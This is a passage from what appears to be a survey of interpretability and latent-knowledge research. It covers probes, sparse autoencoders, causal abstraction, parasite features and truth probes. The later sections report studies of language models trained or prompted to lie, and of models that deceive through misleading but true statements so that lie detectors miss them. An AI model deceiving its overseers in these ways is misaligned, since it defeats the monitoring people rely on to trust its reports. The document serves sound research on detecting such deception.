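Another control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it may preserve all the information in its input. Hewitt and Liang tried this by putting an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on the untrained layer chose the right part of speech 96.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer. The large probe got 97.1%, compared with 97.3% on the trained layer. The linear probe's selectivity on the untrained layer was 20.6 points, so even high selectivity doesn't show that a layer has learned any grammar, because the grammatical information may already be in the embeddings.

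Codelength better separates trained networks from random ones. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, the code for parts of speech on the first layer grew from 209 to 273 kilobits, and the code for types of phrase grew from 603 to 877. In one exception, on the second layer, the variational code for whether two expressions refer to the same thing was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), though the online code was longer.

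*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses, without correcting for the number of places tested, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper ran a similar analysis on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. It found activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success.

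The paper acknowledges that a standard statistical correction removes such correlations. Its greater concern is effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. It proposes testing a finding against randomised versions of the network, and reports that for probes this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many effects substantially smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained network. Each comparison tests something different. For instance, a random rotation preserves the information available to a linear probe but destroys any special role of individual units.

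The paper also warns that passing such a test is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well and all beat the random one.

### Sparse autoencoders find features there too

Random networks have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which look for concepts without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

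*h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m*

The SAE's encoder computes the strengths *z* from *h*, and its decoder stores the directions *d*. There are many more directions than *h* has dimensions, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is called a feature. To interpret the features, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate each one. They then score each description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

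In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random networks, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues represented each word with new random numbers every time it occurred.

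The descriptions may sound more abstract than the features are. In one random network, the strongest examples for a feature were all of the word "small", but the description began by referring to adjectives describing size. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each feature. This number tended to rise in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, which is enough for an SAE to find a feature that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks. Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks, one in single-layer language models and another in networks trained on chess.

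Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the directions that produced them.

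On real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active, were held at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for isolating a known concept in a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test, in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

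However, the most successful baseline was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to move a direction much closer to a real feature than a random direction would be. With completely fixed random directions, the SAE accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. Even so, it matched the ordinary SAE at isolating concepts in one setting. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that an SAE that clearly beat the baselines would be better evidence of real features.

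### What a researcher can claim

Suppose a probe on the SmartVault predictor's activations detects camera tampering with 95% accuracy on new plans where people know the right answer. This shows only that a probe of this kind can predict the labels on similar plans. The predictor may have already computed whether the camera was tampered with, or the probe may have computed it from other information in the activations.

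If the same kind of probe gets only 55% when each familiar type of plan has a random label, then memorising types of plan doesn't explain the original probe's success. That probe could still infer tampering from other facts in the activations, such as the positions of the thief and the camera. A short codelength makes this less likely, because it leaves little room for the probe to make its own inference. The researcher can then claim that the activations have a simple relation to the labels. To attribute that simplicity to the predictor, she also needs to find that the code for the same labels is much longer when the probe reads the raw input.

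Repeating the probe experiment on a predictor with random weights tests whether the probe's accuracy depends on the predictor's training. If the probe still reaches 93%, the network's architecture and input are enough to explain nearly all of the probe's accuracy. If it drops to chance, training made it easier to read either tampering itself or something that coincides with tampering on the labelled plans.

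A viewer's verdict coincides with tampering on all of those plans, so a probe that had learned the viewer's verdict rather than tampering could pass all of these tests. Passing them also doesn't show that the predictor uses what the probe reads, which researchers can only test by changing the activations.

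## Do causal tests show which interpretation is real?

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case of a property that a probe can read but the network never uses. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and we add a neuron to one of its layers. The neuron is 1 when the subject is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model's output doesn't change. A probe on that layer can read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, and no measure of the probe's accuracy or simplicity would reveal that the neuron does nothing. Real models also often contain directions that separate sentences by gender but play no role in choosing the verb's number.

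Researchers therefore turned from reading activations to changing them. If they flip the neuron from −1 to 1 and every output stays the same, the model doesn't use it. If deleting a different neuron does change the output, they learn that it matters but not what it stands for. To test an interpretation, they need to predict how the output should change, and they can get that prediction from an algorithm.

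### Swapping one value

Causal abstraction is the claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm. To test this, researchers match each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to part of the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a small example called the hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four objects, each a list of four numbers. The right answer is "yes" if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

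*y = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))*

A three-layer network learned to answer correctly more than 99% of the time. One hypothesis is that it first computes whether the left pair is equal (*L*) and whether the right pair is equal (*R*), then compares *L* with *R*. The test runs this hypothesized algorithm on one input, the base, but gives *L* the value it has for a second input, the source.

| Run of the algorithm | Left pair | Right pair | *L* | *R* | Answer |
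|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A | B, C | equal | unequal | no |
| Source | D, E | F, F | unequal | equal | no |
| Base, with *L* from the source | A, A | B, C | unequal | unequal | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, although the right answer to each original input is "no". A network that repeated one of its two original answers would fail this test.

To make the same swap in the network, researchers have to decide where *L* is. They use an alignment map *φ*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations *h* into an equally long list of new coordinates *z*. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims.) They set aside some of the coordinates for *L* and others for *R*. They then run the network on both inputs up to this layer and build a new list *z′*, which has the source's values in the coordinates for *L* and the base's values everywhere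 else. The network continues its run from

*h′ = φ⁻¹(z′)*

Each such swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In the equality task, guessing would score about 50%.

The simplest alignment map leaves the activations as they are, so *L* has to be stored in particular neurons. A linear map, usually a rotation, also allows *L* to be a direction across many neurons, and a nonlinear map allows much more complicated encodings. Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search. They choose how many coordinates to give each variable, keep the network's weights fixed, and train *φ* by gradient descent until the network gives the algorithm's answers after swaps. The map is therefore trained on the same answers that are supposed to test it, and a powerful enough map could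 learn to produce them by itself.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a map like this exists very generally. If *φ* can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with no errors on any swap. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
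- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, a property called input-injectivity.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed input-injectivity when they showed that activations contain the same information as the input. The new paper proves that input-injectivity holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with random weights and no rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, but in practice such models seem able to produce every word.

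The proof goes through the network layer by layer, and a single layer shows how it works. The first step is to choose *φ* so that each coordinate on its own identifies the layer's complete state. This is possible because there are only countably many states, while a coordinate can take any real value. Each coordinate then also identifies the input, by input-injectivity.

Swapping the coordinate for *L* puts a label for the source alongside labels for the base in the remaining coordinates. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, where all the coordinates describe the same state, so we can still choose which activations *φ⁻¹* turns it into. The labels identify both the source and the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. In the example above, the source's left pair is unequal and the base's right pair is unequal, so the answer must be "yes".

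The last step is to define *φ⁻¹* so that it sends this combination to activations from which the network outputs "yes", which exist by the third assumption. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, slightly different activations also lead to "yes", so there are uncountably many of them. Only countably many have already been assigned, so every combination can have its own activations, which keeps the map reversible.

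The alignment map then identifies both inputs, looks up the answer, and puts the network into a state that produces it. The network never has to compute *L*, much as Putnam's rock never had to count. The map can't affect an undisturbed run, because *φ⁻¹(φ(h))* is *h*, which is why the theorem requires the network to solve the task by itself. But in a swap between two different inputs, the map can always supply the answer.

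### Networks that can't do the task

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting because it depends on complete information about the network and all its states. They therefore also trained three kinds of map and tested them on swaps held out from training. The nonlinear map was a reversible neural network.

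In the equality task, the map that leaves activations unchanged generally did worst. Linear maps matched *L* and *R* well in the first layers but much less well in the third, as earlier researchers had found. This suggested that the network stored these variables early but did not keep them. With a nonlinear map, however, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The layer at which the network seems to compute *L* therefore depends on the map.

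The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the equality task. Simpler maps did worse on this network and improved gradually as the network trained.

The researchers then studied language models on a task called indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and here it is the second. If the researchers replace the variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

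They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The small trained models scored somewhat lower than their random versions, perhaps because training had concentrated their activations in a few directions, making the information in them harder to separate.

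The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. How well the algorithm matched it before then depended on the map:

| Alignment map | Match with the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
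| Linear | Near-perfect only in the fully trained model, after rising roughly in line with the model's own accuracy |

An untrained model can't do the task, so the 8-layer map must have learned it. This also explains why the maps succeed on swaps that weren't in their training data. A small network can learn to recognise whether two lists of numbers are equal and apply this to new lists, and an alignment map is a small network. When a map generalises, the map may have learned the task rather than the network under study.

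Generalisation can still help if the test is demanding enough. In one experiment, the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences, and the map's accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for who gives and who receives. For ELK, the corresponding test would use a kind of tampering absent from the map's training, though researchers can only run it for kinds they know about.

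Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem promises. The researchers tried a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from it. It scored about 50% under every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the network's activations do identify the first object. The researchers attribute the low score to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. A failed test can therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that training failed to find the right map.

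### Keeping the map simple

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A restricted map may miss variables that the network encodes in a complicated way, while an unrestricted one will match any algorithm. They compare this to the older, also unsettled argument about how complex a probe should be. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that the network encodes a variable linearly should use linear maps, and others will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They feel that their results favour linear encoding, because the linear map's score followed the model's ability most closely, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also learn part of the task.

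In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat linearity as part of a wider question about which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. On this view, a perfect score after an arbitrary rearrangement of the activations need not count. They also knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation that had been found in a pretrained large language model. If none exist, a search restricted to linear maps would not miss any. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies that they think show nonlinear encoding.

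Other researchers want an interpretation to identify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions may not show this. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, gives each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's variables. This is a real restriction if the blocks consist of neurons. But if they consist of coordinates produced by an unrestricted alignment map, the theorem applies again, because its map also gives every variable a separate coordinate.

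Linear maps are not safe either. *Parasite Features*, on which all four authors of the 2025 paper also worked, returns to the neuron that records gender and does nothing. Let *g* be its value and let *n* be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural when *n* is above 0. Suppose that a sentence about one man has (*g*, *n*) = (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman has (1, −0.5). Both verbs are singular, as they should be. (The numbers are invented.)

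Suppose we now choose a linear map with a coordinate halfway between the two directions, *u* = (*g* + *n*)/√2. If we give the man's sentence the woman's value of *u*, the activations move by 1 in *g* and 1 in *n*, to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. If we give the woman's sentence the man's value, they move to (0, −1.5), and the verb is singular. From these swaps we would conclude that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is female, but it never does this. The swaps are misleading because *u* combines *g*, which the model doesn't use here, with *n*, which it does.

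Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can make this connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the inputs within each class lie close enough together. The two directions can be unrelated. Linear maps can also stretch, so a small difference along the first direction can become a large change along the second. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. That limit would make parasite features harder to build but wouldn't eliminate them, because a similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

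They found parasite features in real models using a map only slightly more powerful than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then applies a reversible linear map to just two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, it made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it seemed to find a variable that records whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers, a variable considered plausible in an earlier benchmark. For instance, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. The new map made such swaps succeed, where rotations alone had failed.

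Two further checks suggested that the carry variable was a parasite. The researchers moved the model's activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. When they repeated the test with real subject-verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching output. They also deleted the two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they deleted random pairs of dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions, but it isn't proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. Llama may still have a carry variable that is encoded nonlinearly.

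Researchers disagree about when such a finding is an illusion. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a special case in which a direction with no effect on the output is combined with one that is normally dormant. They considered the result unfaithful because it relies on activity that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead object to connecting directions that are causally unrelated, but they have no general definition of "unrelated" for a neural network. Their first example relies on knowing that in English, a subject's gender doesn't affect whether its verb is singular or plural.

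In the SmartVault, a researcher could run the same kind of test on a supposed variable for whether the camera shows the room. The base might be a plan in which a thief takes the diamond in plain view, and the source a plan in which the camera plays a recording of the undisturbed room. After the swap, the predictor should forecast a diamond on the pedestal. This test goes further than a probe because it yields a prediction about the footage, which anyone can check. But a parasite could also pass, by combining an unused sign of tampering with a direction that makes diamonds appear in the forecast. The researcher would have to rule this out without the background knowledge that made the gender example obvious, since she may not know which facts a superhuman predictor treats as related.

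### Several explanations, and the search for the smallest

Even without parasites, causal tests may not single out one explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

The equality task shows how two algorithms can both pass. Suppose one layer of a network contains only two numbers, *L* and *R*, each 1 if its pair is equal and 0 if not, and the rest of the network answers "yes" if *L* and *R* are the same. The natural reading is that by this layer the network has computed whether each pair is equal but has not yet compared the results. But we can also describe the layer using *L* and *M*, where *M* is 1 if *L* and *R* are the same and 0 if not. This map is reversible, because *L* and *M* determine *R*. On this second reading, the network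 has already computed the answer, *M*, and *L* is no longer needed.

The result of every swap fits both readings. If we replace *M* and keep *L*, the reverse map adjusts *R* so that the network outputs the new *M*. If we replace *L* and keep *M*, it adjusts *R* so that the answer doesn't change. The second algorithm predicts both results. But the two readings still differ on whether the network has the answer at this point. Readings of the SmartVault's predictor could likewise differ on whether it has inferred a theft or only has the facts from which one could infer it.

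Here the first reading is simpler, because it uses the activations as they are. A general rule might be to prefer the simplest explanation that passes the causal tests, but finding it can be extremely hard. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies this problem for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections between them, and it is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network. The paper considers both the problem of finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a single input and the problem of finding the smallest one that is sufficient for every input.

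Both problems are NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. Given a set of points with lines between some of them, the known problem asks whether there are *k* points that are all connected to one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each point, one for each line, and two more. They choose its weights so that it has a sufficient circuit of

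*k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2*

neurons exactly when *k* such points exist. For *k* = 3, the circuit has eight neurons, which stand for the three lines and three points of a triangle plus the two extra ones. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also be a fast way to find the connected points.

The search can be unmanageable even when the circuit is small. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 10,000, which is too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under another widely accepted conjecture, no method can confine the explosion in running time to the size of the circuit, even if the network also has few outputs and small weights. They report that good approximations are also infeasible to compute.

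These results are about the worst case. The proof uses networks built to encode hard problems, and trained networks may be much easier to search. Researchers can also settle for a small circuit without knowing whether it is the smallest. But to argue that an explanation is right because it is the simplest, they have to rule out every simpler one, and they may have no practical way to do that for a large network.

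## What have probes for truth found in language models?

The simplest direct translator would be a single direction in a network's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. Such a probe is far too small to contain a model of how people judge footage, but it could read off such a judgement if the network has computed one. Researchers have looked for a truth direction in language models since at least 2022. One early method used no labels, which is attractive for ELK because a human simulator learns from labels.

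### Truth as consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, even when we don't know which.

The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it. One, *x⁺*, answers "Yes", and the other, *x⁻*, answers "No". The researchers run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.

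The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe that merely detected "Yes" would be perfectly consistent. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations. They subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so both groups have the same centre. They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Its loss on one question is

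*[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

The first term is for consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is for confidence. Without it, the probe could give every text a probability of 0.5. Here are some possible outputs for the question about cats, with invented numbers:

| *p(x⁺)*, "Yes" | *p(x⁻)*, "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
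| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

CCS answers the question by averaging *p(x⁺)* and 1 − *p(x⁻)*. In the second row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so even a perfect probe sorts the questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

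The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed to withstand misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompts may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

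Another of their results raised doubts about the loss. They took the difference between the two sets of activations for each question and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This standard technique, principal component analysis, doesn't use consistency, yet it reached 70.1%.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has nothing to do with truth in particular. Let *g(q)* be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Consider the probe with

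*p(x⁺) = g(q)* and *p(x⁻) = 1 − g(q)*

The two probabilities add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer to every question is *g(q)*. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that we can make any probe give any set of answers without changing its loss, as in the last two rows of the table. We do this by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we want.

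These theorems allow any function as a probe, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and that training may not find it. The result then depends on which of the available features training is most likely to find. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

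Farquhar and colleagues tested that assumption by adding other features. In one experiment, they gave film reviews labelled positive or negative to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Every unsupervised method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

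In a more natural version, the text said that Alice was an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately, regardless of the review. Exactly one text in each pair agrees with Alice, so a probe that detects agreement with her satisfies the loss as well as one that detects truth. But the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, which Farquhar and colleagues note could produce the same result.

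In the third experiment, the prompts never included Alice's opinion of the text to be classified. The model saw examples in which she classified texts by topic. She was right except when the topic was a company, when she gave wrong answers and explained that she did so because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights, and they did well on all other topics. A researcher who could check only those other topics would have had no reason to prefer one kind of probe to the other. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate, although the model's activations also formed visible clusters by Alice's opinion.

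A probe for the review and a probe for Alice's opinion belong to the same family and have the same number of weights, so a penalty on complexity would not favour either. Simplicity limits how much a probe can compute, but it doesn't determine which of the network's features the probe uses. If the network already represents what somebody believes, the human simulator can be as simple as the direct translator.

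Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. They therefore expect that adding more consistency conditions will not isolate the model's own knowledge.

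### Wrong answers for Bob

A supervised probe trained on correct labels did well in all of these experiments. For ELK, such a probe would also have to stay accurate on questions that people can't label and that the model answers incorrectly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test whether it does.

They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the review task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Eight base models and twelve datasets gave 96 of these "quirky" models. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller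 number in a sum.

In the most important test, they trained linear probes only on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that followed Bob's labels had an AUC of 0.53 on his hard questions, while a probe trained on correct labels reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best transferred probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

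| Probe | Trained on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | All questions | 36% |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap when the test didn't also involve harder questions. The unsupervised methods did worse when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, although training without labels was supposed to be their advantage. CCS was also sensitive to how questions were phrased. With Mistral 7B, the share of the gap it recovered after training on Alice's easy questions fell from 67% to −1% when the researchers phrased the questions in many different ways.

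The experiment resembles ELK in that the labels can't distinguish a probe for the right answer from a probe for the model's output, because the two are the same on Alice's questions. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes in later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training task as the best probe does. The rule is useful, but they needed the correct answers to Bob's questions to see that it worked.

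The experiment is easier than the SmartVault in other ways. Training rewarded the model for working out correct answers in Alice's prompts, which differ from Bob's by little more than a name. Training also changed the base models only slightly. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% in a comparison without the largest model. Most importantly, the experiment has no equivalent of a careful human viewer who is right on every easy question and wrong on some hard ones. Bob's labels are wrong on many easy questions too, so a probe that read Bob's judgement would have failed on Alice's training data.

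### Truth, likelihood and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that supervised truth probes fail on sentences with "not". They also found that CCS fails to generalise in basic ways. A probe trained on sentences without negations might have learned only which names go together, and "Paris" goes with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

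Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their datasets to separate truth from features like this. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, plus negations of the first two kinds. Negated statements also separate truth from likelihood. For negated translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest LLaMA-2 model gave it was −0.89, because "not" is often followed by the word that would make the statement true if "not" were removed.

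The match between truth directions for different subjects depended on the model's size. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, "larger than" statements separated into true and false along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated along the same direction. In both models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained on the likelihood of text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets, so the models represented more than likelihood.

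Marks and Tegmark also changed the model's activations. They took the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, and added the difference (true minus false) to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the 13-billion-parameter model became as confident in the false statements as it was in true ones, this scored 0.85. Subtracting the difference from the activations for true statements scored 0.97 in the other direction. The direction found by logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although its probe classified these statements about equally well.

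But the direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it predicts truth poorly elsewhere. This may be because truth and likelihood coincide almost perfectly in ordinary statements about Spanish words, but Marks and Tegmark list the effect among the questions they couldn't answer. A direction can therefore make a model label false statements as true without being the direction for truth.

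They also acknowledge that their statements are all uncontroversial, so the probes may detect what people commonly believe rather than truth. This was the conceptual half of Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, and better datasets only partly answer it. Herrmann and Levinstein later observed that adding negations to a dataset is easy, but removing every other property that coincides with truth is much harder.

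### Personas and trained liars

Recent tests suggest that this worry was justified. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They ran eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false claims reliably, especially when they had to separate right from wrong answers given by the same character. This is the same problem as with Alice, but here the models wrote the responses themselves and several of the probes come from supervised work.

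Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared prompted lies with lies trained into the model. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to lie and checked in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. The two activation probes and the classifier that used output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but Cooney had kept only models whose beliefs were visible there, which favoured the judge.

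According to the post announcing *Did you lie?*, most earlier models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The same question arises for the quirky models. A linear probe can read the right answer from their activations in Bob's prompts almost as well as in Alice's, but this doesn't settle whether the model believes the answer or only has it available while applying Bob's rule.

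Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. ELK is less exposed to this problem because overseers can ask directly whether the diamond is in the room.

### The model that always said yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied a case in which a probe found the right answer in a model that gave the wrong one. They reached a more ordinary explanation than that the model was hiding what it knew.

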